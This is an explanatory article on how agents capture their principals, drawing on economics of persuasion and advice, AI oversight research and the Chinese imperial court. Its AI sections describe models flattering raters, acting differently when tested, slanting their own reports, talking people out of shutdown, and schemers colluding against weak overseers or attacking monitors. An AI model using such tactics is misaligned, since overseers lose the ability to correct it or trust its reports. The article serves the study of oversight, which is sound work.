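# Captured principals in human institutions as analogues for AI influence over overseers

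## Principals, agents and what it means to capture a principal

A captured principal is a person or body that keeps formal authority over an agent but whose decisions have come to serve that agent. The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who ought to direct and check the work, but the agent usually knows more about it. Emperors were principals to their ministers, and presidents are principals to their intelligence services. The people who train and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems are increasingly in the same position. An agent captures its principal by shaping what the principal knows, how the principal judges it, or what the principal wants, and the principal may not notice the change.

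### Selling a house

Most people who encounter the problem do so on a small scale, such as when they sell a house. The estate agent knows the local market better than most owners do. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) examines how this gap affects the agent's advice. Under the usual American contract, the seller's agent keeps about 1.5 percent of each extra dollar on the price but bears much of the cost of advertising and showing the house. If another week on the market costs the agent $200 in money and time, waiting pays the agent only if it raises the price by more than $13,333 (200 divided by 0.015). The owner of a $300,000 house would gladly wait a week for a rise of that size, which is over four percent.

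So the agent has reason to recommend accepting an early, fairly low offer. An owner who understands this may still do best to follow the recommendation, because the agent's knowledge is worth more to the owner than the bias costs, and the owner cannot tell biased advice from unbiased advice.

Estate agents also sell their own houses, and then they have every reason to hold out for the right price. Levitt and Syverson compared about 3,300 such sales with some 95,000 ordinary ones in the Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002. After controlling for the features of the house and neighbourhood, they found that the agents' own houses sold for about 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Rival explanations fit less well. If agents simply worked harder for themselves, their houses should have sold faster. Better houses, in ways the data did not record, would explain the higher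 price but would not easily explain the longer wait.

The gap was also larger when the owner knew less. It was 2.3 percent on blocks where the houses were most alike, so that a neighbour's sale was a good guide to price, and 4.3 percent on the most varied blocks. It fell from 4.9 percent in 1992–1995 to 2.9 percent in 2000–2002, as the internet gave ordinary sellers access to listings and recent prices. Much else changed in the housing market over that decade, so the comparison between blocks is perhaps the better evidence.

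### Four routes

The house seller is a mildly captured principal, mostly because the estate agent knows things the seller does not. Four other ways of capturing a principal need separate names, because a defence against one can fail to stop another.

Information control means deciding which facts reach the principal, in what order and from whom. An agent can do this while saying only true things. Levitt and Syverson mention the travel agent who brings up only the airlines that pay the best commission.

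An agent can disclose all the relevant facts and still steer the principal by choosing what to compare them with or which option to present as the natural one. This takes little conflict of interest. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the principal about several projects and shares the principal's preferences, except that the adviser ignores what the principal could gain by rejecting them all. For example, a research department may want something funded while the board might rather keep its money. The department tends to propose the project that looks better on its face, because the board is more likely to approve it, even when both would do better with a different one.

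Preference shaping changes what the principal wants or counts as a good result, rather than what the principal believes. An estate agent can do this without misstating any price, by convincing the owner that the point of selling is to be done with it by summer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, describes how an AI system could prevent a person from shutting it down either by disabling the off switch or by talking the person out of wanting to press it.

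The remaining route is flattery, which the principal does much to encourage. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that employees have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor's own judgment is used to evaluate them. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know some number X, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can work to get an estimate S = X + e, where the error e shrinks with effort, and the boss has a rougher estimate, B = X + u. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to B.

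With independent errors that average zero, the expected squared gap between S and B is Var(e) + Var(u). Effort shrinks the first term, so the scheme rewards effort. But an employee who learns something about u, the boss's mistake, can shift the report towards B and shrink the second term without learning anything about X. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest.

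Hanson noticed that a boss who faced this problem should hide their opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. One of his explanations is that bosses have their own bosses, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. In either version, the reward scheme is enough to make employees agree with the boss, even if they have no hidden agenda.

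### What does not count as capture

Bribery and plain disobedience can ruin a principal's affairs without touching the principal's mind. An official who takes money to approve an unsafe bridge knows that the bridge is unsafe. A subordinate who ignores an order leaves the superior's wishes as they were, and the superior will object on finding out. (The word "capture" is most familiar from the study of regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate, where writers sometimes use it to cover bribes as well. The narrower sense is more useful here, since the remedies differ.)

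A coup goes further and removes the principal. The essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* retells one as a failure of control over agents. The Mamluks were boys, mostly from Turkic peoples, whom Muslim rulers bought as slaves, trained for ten to fifteen years, converted to Islam and then freed to serve as elite soldiers. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt bought about a thousand of them. When he died, during the crusade that had landed in 1249, his wife and a court eunuch concealed the death and ran the state with the Mamluk commanders. Hiding the death was information control, at the expense of everyone outside the palace. The sultan's son Turanshah then came to claim the throne and threatened to purge the senior Mamluks, and they killed him on 2 May 1250. They later named a ten-year-old from the old dynasty as sultan for appearance's sake, and Mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria for 267 years. The boy had the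 title but made no decisions, so there were no decisions of his to influence.

### Capture and good counsel

Good advisers also change people's minds, and would be of little use if they didn't. A doctor who persuades a patient to want an operation has changed the patient's beliefs and plans, perhaps despite strong resistance. A definition of capture needs to distinguish it from this kind of persuasion.

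Byrnes argues that it is hard to draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation, because people's goals are partly unsettled and true information can change them. He suggests that in ordinary speech, a person has been manipulated when their action traces back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, the pressing was really Bob's doing. But this treats the will as having no causes of its own, which makes less sense the better one can predict a person. Whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends on whether they like it.

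Byrnes then goes through the definitions that others have proposed. One could compare what the person wants now with what they would have wanted had the adviser done nothing. Max Harms, who proposed this as a stopgap, conceded that it counts a conversation about the history of philosophy as an offence. One could instead ask whether the adviser moved the person towards the conclusions they would reach after unlimited reflection. Byrnes takes this more seriously, but he doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and has no idea how to train a machine to aim at it. Or one could require the adviser not to care what the person ends up wanting. His objection to this seems the most telling: nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and understanding changes what people want.

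Byrnes wants a definition strict enough to hold up inside a future AI system that has strong aims of its own and is very good at predicting people. Courts and auditors get by with rougher definitions, and for judging institutions it may be enough to ask whether the principal would reach the same judgment after seeing information the agent did not control. A doctor's patient, for example, can get a second opinion. House sellers mostly could not look up what their neighbours' houses had sold for in 1993, but they could by 2001. The shrinking gap suggests that some of the earlier sellers would have decided differently with that information.

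The test has weak points. An honest adviser can be wrong, so a judgment that the principal abandons after getting new information is a sign of capture only if the errors tend to favour the agent, as they did with the houses. The test also needs an independent channel, a source that the agent neither controls nor can predict. And it works poorly against preference shaping, because a principal whose aims have already shifted will judge the new information by the new aims and may endorse the decision again. Byrnes remarks that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy, in hindsight, about the brainwashing. For changes in aims, a better test is whether the principal would have agreed beforehand to the process that changed them.

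### How people oversee AI systems

In AI, an overseer is a person, or a model standing in for a person, who evaluates, approves or corrects a system. Oversight begins in training. Cotra (2021) writes in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that training a modern AI model is more like hiring an employee than building a machine. Developers start with a network of simple units joined by connections of random strength. They give it a task and score the result, and an automatic procedure adjusts the connections so that the score would have been slightly higher. After millions or billions of repetitions, they have a model that scores well, but they usually don't know much about how it does so.

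When a task has no answer key, human raters can score the model's attempts by how useful they seem, and training pushes the model towards whatever earned approval. These raters are in much the same position as Prendergast's boss. They compare each answer with their own sense of what a good answer looks like, so an answer that is right and one that only looks right to them get the same score. Ratings of this kind can therefore encourage sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell people what they already believe or want to hear.

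Before release, developers and outside bodies test the finished model by observing it in staged situations, some designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The results are a guide to later conduct only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. The full study, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), adds that this already threatens the validity of some audits. The experts interviewed for the study disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model yield meaningful evidence at all.

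Many AI systems now carry out long tasks in many steps and ask a person for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that this provides much oversight. The systems produce plans, intermediate results and requests faster than anyone can read them, and after enough of them the person tends to approve without looking closely. The person also sees largely the system's own account of its work, which may conceal a failure or misstate what a piece of software returned. They think a human in the loop helps only if that human "can independently see into the loop". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the choice of which signals to show the overseer as an open problem.

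Overseers have a richer source than the final report. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text that researchers call the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading it as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, and Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues rate it the most informative signal currently available. But the model produces this text too, and Mitchell and her co-authors cite evidence that it does not always reflect what drove the action.

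There is far too much of this text for people to read, so other models read it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one leading AI system to review the actions and reasoning of another. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, such monitors are now the main oversight of the systems that AI companies run internally, and the companies often build them from their own internal models. The same company may therefore have built both the monitor and the system it checks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a further concern about circularity, which is that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that will later oversee AI systems, a misbehaving system could attack the oversight too.

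Some evidence about what an AI system does comes from sources other than the system itself. Security and network logs record a program's actions whether or not its output mentions them, and they are most useful when a harmful action is obviously harmful. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes, and developers have begun to use simple versions of this in products. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues consider the more advanced versions promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. In May 2026, UK AISI still judged that existing methods largely worked well for the systems of the time. But by December, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than they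 had expected.

### The eight-year-old heir

Cotra gives the best-known analogy between AI oversight and a human principal who lacks the knowledge to supervise an agent. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no trusted adult to turn to, and must hire a grown-up to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. Cotra describes three types among the many applicants. Saints sincerely want to look after the child's long-term interests, sycophants will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions, and schemers want the company for their own purposes.

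The child cannot see a résumé or call a former employer, and has to rely on a work trial or an interview. If the child asks the candidates to explain their strategies and picks the explanation that makes the most sense, the winner may be a sycophant with a terrible plan that sounds good to an eight-year-old, or a schemer who says whatever will get the job. If the child looks for the candidate whose decisions are most like the child's own, a candidate who really does decide like an eight-year-old will sink the company, and a schemer can imitate one for as long as the trial lasts. The child might also let several candidates run things for a while and keep whoever produces the best results. But the child judges those results, and all three types of candidate can deliver happiness or a large bank balance this year.

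In the analogy, the child is the human developer, the hiring process is training, and the applicants are the different models that training might produce, all of which score well. Nearly everything the child learns about the candidates comes from the candidates themselves, so the working test has almost no independent information to use.

Cotra offers the story as an intuition and says it is imperfect. The child is a weaker principal than any real developer, who can at least retrain a model and look inside it a little. Some researchers think the characters are too human and expect advanced models to behave more like tools, without any long-term goals. A related dispute is about how much the economics of human agents implies for AI. Those who accept the story still disagree about whether the candidates could police one another. Optimists would reward a sycophant for reporting a schemer, since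 the sycophant would gain approval and lose nothing. Pessimists expect most of the candidates to be schemers, who do not care about approval and have more to gain by cooperating with each other once they are jointly stronger than the child.

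## The prosecutor and the judge: how selective evidence steers a rational decision-maker

Information control can work even on a principal who reasons perfectly, hears only true reports and knows exactly what the agent wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an agent can often steer such a principal by choosing what evidence to gather. The paper calls the agent the "sender" and the principal the "receiver". "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

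Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so the judge convicts if the chance of guilt is 0.5 or more. Both start out believing the chance of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result, whatever it is.

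With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result therefore means the chance of guilt is exactly 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict.

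| Investigation (per 100 defendants) | Convictions | Guilty people freed | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants despite knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent. The verdicts are right 70 percent of the time, the same as if the judge had no evidence and acquitted everyone. For every 100 defendants, the investigation only replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. Understanding the prosecutor's motives doesn't help the judge, because verdicts that ignore the evidence would still be right 70 percent of the time.

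The prosecutor designs the investigation so that a result clearing the defendant is conclusive and an incriminating result is barely enough for the judge to convict. If the investigation cleared some guilty people, the prosecutor could have it incriminate them instead, which would make incriminating results both more common and more convincing. If incriminating results were stronger than the judge required, the prosecutor could have the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people and the judge would still convict.

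The example assumes that a judge who is exactly undecided will convict. This assumption makes little difference here, since incriminating 29 innocent people instead of 30 would make guilt slightly more likely than not and still produce 59 convictions. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) points out that one common defence of the assumption is less convincing for weaker senders. That defence holds that a sender with full power to commit can also steer the receiver's choice in a tie.

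### Why beliefs must average to the prior

Bayes's rule does limit the prosecutor. The beliefs the judge might hold after seeing the result, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the belief the judge holds beforehand (the prior). A judge who expected the evidence to raise their estimate of guilt on average would already have reason to raise it. In the example, the judge's estimate falls to 0 with probability 0.4 and rises to 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages to the prior of 0.3 (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5).

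So an investigation that sometimes increases suspicion must sometimes reduce it. But the verdict doesn't change in proportion to the judge's belief. Lowering the belief from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway, while raising it to 0.5 wins a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes's rule requires only that the possible beliefs average to the prior, so for any spread of beliefs that does, some investigation produces it.

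The sender can therefore choose the beliefs first and work out the investigation afterwards. Let v(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ, and let τₖ be the probability of the result that leads to belief μₖ. The most the sender can get from a prior μ₀ is

V(μ₀) = max Σ τₖ v(μₖ), subject to Σ τₖ μₖ = μ₀.

The sender's best expected payoff is the greatest height at the prior reached by any straight line joining points on the graph of v. Plotting that height for every prior gives the concave envelope, the lowest curve that never dips below v and never bends upwards. For the prosecutor, v is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The best line runs from the origin to the top of that step, so its height at a prior of μ is 2μ, or 0.6 when the prior is 0.3. The sender gains from persuasion whenever the envelope lies above v at the prior.

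The picture also shows what a stricter judge would achieve. If the judge convicted only when the chance of guilt reached 0.9, the best line would reach 0.3/0.9, and the prosecutor could win only 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about three of them wrongful. A judge who could commit to acquitting in every case short of certainty would force the prosecutor to reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this kind of commitment works whenever one outcome is worst for the sender. The promise would be hard to keep, because a judge who puts the chance of guilt at 0.95 will want to convict.

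### Advice without commitment

The prosecutor's scheme works because the judge sees whatever result the investigation produces. If the prosecutor instead knew the truth privately and could say anything, the prosecutor would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would ignore it and acquit everyone.

Cheap talk is economists' term for messages that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect either side's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only an adviser knows it. The principal sets the budget and loses the square of its distance from the right number. The adviser loses the square of the budget's distance from a number 0.1 higher.

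Exact reports can't work here, because the adviser would inflate them and the principal would learn to discount them. But a vague report can work if the adviser says "low" when the right number is under 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the principal responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right number is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so the adviser has no reason to lie.

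This adviser can sustain at most two messages. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, so three ranges would take up more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1.

With cheap talk, the principal loses about 0.031 on average, compared with 0.083 with no advice and zero with full information. The adviser loses about 0.041 on average, but would lose only 0.01 under full disclosure. An adviser who could commit to a reporting rule would choose to reveal everything, and both would be better off. In the courtroom, by contrast, the power to commit helps only the prosecutor. Whether a principal should want an agent to be bound by its own reporting rules therefore depends on how far their interests diverge.

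### Reports that the sender can sometimes corrupt

Most official reports fall between the bound prosecutor and the free talker. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model a head of state who wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. The firm can make a large investment of 2, a small investment of 1, or none. The large investment earns 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while the small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it believes the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, and the small one if it believes the chance is between 1/4 and 3/4.

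The leader announces how the bank will prepare the report. With some probability the bank is independent and prepares it as announced. Otherwise, the leader secretly dictates the report. The firm sees the report but doesn't know whether the leader dictated it.

If the bank is always independent, the leader asks for a blurred report that is right three times in four. The firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, an average of 1.5, and expects a profit of 1/4. It would expect the same profit with no report.

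Suppose the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time. The firm would no longer trust good news from the blurred report, so the leader asks for a perfectly accurate one. Good news is then true three times in four, even with the leader's interference, and the firm invests 2 when it hears good news and nothing otherwise. Average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. When the bank is weaker, the leader must let more bad news through to make the good news believable.

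But if independence falls even slightly below two-thirds, no report can make good news convincing. The leader then gains nothing by providing information, the firm invests 1, and its profit drops back to 1/4. Since the firm does best at exactly two-thirds, deliberately reducing the bank's independence would be a risky way to get better information. Wherever the sender and receiver are in conflict, some combination of prior and credibility produces such a collapse, though it rarely happens when credibility is close to perfect.

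The judge gets no such benefit from mistrust. Suppose the prosecutor can sometimes dictate the laboratory's result and always makes it incriminating when able to. If the result is beyond the prosecutor's control at least 4/7 of the time, the prosecutor can compensate by making the official tests more accurate, which keeps the overall share of innocent defendants incriminated at 3/7 and the conviction rate at 60 percent. Below 4/7, convictions fall to zero, but the judge is right 70 percent of the time in either case.

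A sender may also run tests beyond those announced and report only the convenient ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) identifies when this does not reduce the sender's power in the settings economists usually study. Roughly, the sender's best investigation must never leave the receiver with a belief that the sender would want to change by testing further. The prosecutor's investigation meets this condition because the defendants it clears are certainly innocent and the judge convicts the rest. The leader's blurred report does not, because after bad news there is still a 1/4 chance that the economy is good, and another test might raise that chance above 3/4.

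In other cases the receiver can check only how often the sender uses each message, as when an employer knows how many top grades a school awards but not who deserved them. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) finds that this can shut down communication completely when the sender gains most from a favourable message in the cases where the receiver would least want to act on it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend full commitment as a fair approximation in many settings. The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and leading medical journals accept only trials that were registered before any patient enrolled. They also show that the sender can hide results without changing the outcome, provided the receiver knows which tests the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender discloses. In a later review of the field, Kamenica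 (2019) judged that full commitment matches the real institution more closely than this alternative in most applications. That judgement is easier to accept for courts and drug trials than for a minister briefing a ruler in private.

### Competing senders

An obvious remedy is to let the defence order tests too. Suppose a defence lawyer wants an acquittal as much as the prosecutor wants a conviction, and either can order any test. Whenever the judge is about to convict without being certain of guilt, the defence gains by ordering a conclusive test, since it might produce an acquittal. The prosecutor has the same incentive when the judge is about to acquit without being certain of innocence. One side or the other therefore keeps ordering tests until the judge knows the truth, and all 100 verdicts are correct.

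Whether competition between senders produces more information depends on what each side can reveal. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that its effect is ambiguous in general. They also identified the condition under which competing senders always reveal at least as much as colluding ones would, which is roughly that each sender can add any further information to what the others reveal. A defence lawyer with no access to the laboratory cannot do this. Competition also achieves little if the senders want the same thing, as with two prosecutors who would both be content with the investigation that one of them designed.

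Competition between senders may increase disclosure without making it complete. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models identical senders who each want the receiver to choose their own proposal. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but disclosure becomes full only as that number approaches infinity. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found that two senders in the laboratory together revealed more than one did, and the receiver earned more, but the senders did not reach the full disclosure that theory predicted.

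*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a person who consults several AI advisers, none of which shares the person's goals. One example is a doctor whose AI advisers all aim for good treatment for the patient, but each also favours a different manufacturer's drugs. If every relevant manufacturer has an adviser, the biases cancel out in the average.

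The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the person's own. Let u(a, y) be the value to the person of taking action a when the state of the world is y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to adviser i. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

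The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the advisers' goals, so the condition is that the person's goals lie within ε of this hull, up to a constant.

Suppose too that a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the person their best action. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, meaning that no adviser gains by changing strategy alone, the person does at most 2ε worse than with that aligned adviser. Any adviser could switch to being perfectly helpful, and the person would then do as well as possible, whichever adviser switched. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each rates the current outcome at least as highly as the helpful one. Taking the weighted average of those ratings shows that the same holds by the person's standards, apart from an error of ε on each side. If the person tries out the advisers and then hires only the best, the result holds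 without the assumption about teaching.

Their experiments mostly tested whether the condition is plausible. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios, then score them again under 100 rewordings of its instructions, each standing for an imperfectly aligned adviser. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about 52 percent less error than the best single one. When the target was movie ratings from real people, the best combination had about 75 percent less error, with weights that did not have to add up to 1. A simple average performed poorly, and on the movie ratings it did worse than the best single adviser. In simulated markets of up to six advisers, adding a second adviser usually brought a significant improvement.

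The condition fails when all the advisers are biased in the same direction. If every adviser prefers prescribing some drug to prescribing none, no weighted combination of their goals can match those of a doctor who sometimes prefers to prescribe nothing. Collina and colleagues also show that advisers whose errors are random and independent will satisfy the condition if there are enough of them. But with ten actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires 415 advisers. Fewer may well be enough, since this is a worst-case guarantee. However many advisers there are, averaging won't remove an error they all share.

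Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the advisers play an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute, and that the person draws correct conclusions from everything the advisers reveal. They also assume that each adviser commits to its way of responding, as a deployed model with fixed weights roughly does. They expect this last assumption to fit less well as AI systems become more changeable.

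### One misaligned adviser

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much a single misaligned adviser could still help a person when there are no competing advisers. In the paper's model, a person guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI adviser knows all the answers and wants the person to say "yes" as often as possible. As in the courtroom, the adviser commits to a reporting rule that the person knows.

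Let R₀ be the score the person expects from the prior alone, and R the highest score they can expect when the adviser pursues its own goal as well as it can. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

So the adviser supplies at most half of the points the person was missing. Guessing from the prior gets at least half of the answers right, so R is at most 3/2 of R₀. The model guarantees only that the person does no worse than R₀.

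If the answers are independent, the person gains nothing, because the adviser can treat each question as the prosecutor treats a defendant, raising the belief in "yes" to exactly one half wherever it starts lower. When the answers are linked, a message that does this for one question may reveal the answer to another. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six linked questions in which the person's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31 or about 1.26. The highest possible ratio is between that and 3/2.

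The proof of the ceiling uses a decoy. The adviser draws a second, made-up set of answers from the prior and shows the person both sets without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so the person may as well say "yes" wherever either set does. The adviser can always do this, so its best scheme must produce at least as many "yes" guesses as the decoy does. Beyond a certain point, each extra "yes" lowers the person's accuracy.

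### What the judge has to know

The judge's 70 percent accuracy depends on knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the laboratory always finds the truth, but the prosecutor has arranged for it to incriminate everyone. The judge then convicts all 100 defendants and is right in only 30 cases, far worse than with no evidence. Likewise, a principal who doesn't know how the agent selected the evidence can do worse than if they had seen none.

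Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that an incriminating result leaves the judge exactly undecided, so even a little outside evidence would help the judge a great deal. But an agent who expects the principal to check may change its own reports. In the model of *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), easier checking makes the sender's best public message less informative and can push the sender towards manipulation and repression. Other models predict that it makes senders more open, so it is unsettled how an independent channel affects the agent's candour.

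Real receivers also make mistakes with probabilities. A judge who forgot that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and started from even odds, would conclude from the prosecutor's incriminating result that the chance of guilt is 70 percent, when it is actually 50 percent. The prosecutor could then loosen the tests until they incriminated everyone, and the judge would still convict.

Kamenica and Gentzkow found a hint of such mistakes in lobbying. In their example, a lobby funds research to influence a rational politician. It should commission either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely its interests match the public's. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbies may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the real payoffs may differ from those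 in the example.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory to measure how well AI models persuade. Stronger models changed their audience's opinions more, and training by trial and error made a small model about as persuasive as much larger ones. But the audience was another language model. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts and broadly found its changes of opinion reasonable, which is weak evidence about how people themselves would respond.

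The analysis so far holds the receiver's goals fixed. Suppose the prosecutor could first persuade the judge that wrongful convictions matter less, so that the judge convicted at a 0.4 chance of guilt. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate 45 of the 70 innocent defendants, and the judge would convict 75 people and reach the right verdict in only 55 of the 100 cases. By the old standard, this is worse than having no evidence, but by the new one it is no worse. If the standard fell to 0.3, the prosecutor could skip the investigation and win every case. (The discussion of bank supervisors before 2008 covers models of how such preferences change.)

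## Emperors and ministers: control of what the ruler hears in imperial China

Unlike the judge in the courtroom model, Chinese rulers rarely knew how their evidence had been gathered, because ministers, secretaries and eunuchs decided which reports reached them and in what form. Han Fei (c. 280–233 BCE), a prince of the small state of Han, made the danger of such control a main subject of his handbook for rulers. He wrote in the last decades before the state of Qin united China by conquest in 221 BCE.

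Han Fei listed five ways in which ministers block a ruler. They shut him off from others, take over the state's wealth, issue orders as they please, do good deeds in their own name, and build cliques. Another chapter adds the people they work through, such as the ruler's bedfellows, attendants and relatives, and eloquent speakers, who can easily sway a ruler who seldom hears open debate. Han Fei thought this could happen too slowly for the ruler to notice. In Watson's translation, *Han Feizi*, ministers turn the ruler little by little "until he is facing east where before he faced west".

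His best-known advice was that rulers should hide their likes and dislikes. *The Two Handles*, a chapter of the same book, describes what happened to rulers who didn't. King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, and many people in his state starved themselves. Duke Huan of Qi liked unusual food, so a courtier steamed his own son's head and served it to him. Zikuai, the king of Yan, admired worthy men, so his minister Zizhi insisted that he would refuse the throne if the king offered it. *Submerged by Absolute Power* (Pines, 2013) says the king was tricked into giving Zizhi the throne. Some of these stories have surely been exaggerated, but the courtiers in them behave like Prendergast's yes-men, who report whatever the boss already thinks.

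A ruler who keeps quiet still has to find out what is going on. Han Fei advised him to have a minister say what he would do, give him the job on that basis, and then compare the result with the promise. The ruler should punish ministers who did more than they had promised as well as those who did less, and stop officials from talking to each other. Pines points out that this scheme has a gap, because somebody has to tell the ruler the results. Han Fei trusted nobody at court and never explained who else would do it. He fell back on impartial "laws and methods", and wanted the ruler to follow them without adding any wishes of his own. Pines argues that this would shift real power to the ruler's entourage, the people Han Fei had warned against.

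Han Fei was also an adviser looking for an employer, and he may have exaggerated. Pines cites a count of six rulers murdered by subordinates in the Warring States period, compared with well over fifty in the period before it. Pines suspects that Han Fei hoped to frighten rulers into trusting him.

European writers reached some of the same conclusions. Francis Bacon, the English statesman, warned in his essay *Of Counsel* that if a king shows his own inclination in council, his counsellors will "sing him a song of placebo" (Latin for "I shall please"). He advised kings to ask for opinions privately and in a group, since people speak more boldly alone and more carefully in company. Machiavelli relied less on concealment. In the chapter of *The Prince* on flatterers, he wrote that a prince should make it known that the truth doesn't offend him, but let only a few wise people speak it, and only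 when he asks, though he should ask them about everything. Machiavelli doubted that this would help a foolish prince, who could govern well only by handing everything to one very able minister, and that minister would soon take the state from him.

### The deer and the horse

Zhao Gao, the chief minister of the Second Emperor of Qin (r. 210–207 BCE), is the standard Chinese example of a minister who captured his ruler. In the main account, written about a century later by the historian Sima Qian, Zhao Gao warned the young emperor that if he sat in open court he could make mistakes and show his ministers his weaknesses. He advised the emperor to stay deep inside the palace and let Zhao Gao and a few attendants bring business to him, advice that Han Fei might have approved of. The emperor agreed, and soon Zhao Gao was deciding everything.

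Zhao Gao then turned on the chancellor, Li Si. Years earlier, Li Si had persuaded the king of Qin to imprison Han Fei, and had sent Han Fei poison before he could plead his case to the king. Now Zhao Gao had Li Si arrested for treason and tortured until he confessed. When Li Si wrote a petition to the emperor, Zhao Gao told a clerk to throw it away. He also sent more than ten of his followers to the prison posing as imperial inspectors. Each time Li Si told them he was innocent, they had him beaten. When the emperor sent his own inspector to check the confession, Li Si took him for another impostor and confessed again. The emperor was grateful to Zhao Gao for exposing a traitor.

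Sima Qian gives two accounts of a famous episode from 207 BCE. In one, Zhao Gao is planning a coup and wants to know which officials will oppose him, so he presents the emperor with a deer and calls it a horse. The emperor laughs and asks the people around him. Some say nothing, some call it a horse, and some call it a deer. Zhao Gao later brings charges against those who said "deer", and everyone then fears him. The test worked because the question was so easy. An official who backed Zhao Gao on taxation might have agreed with him, but one who called a deer a horse could only be showing obedience, and everyone else in the room could see it.

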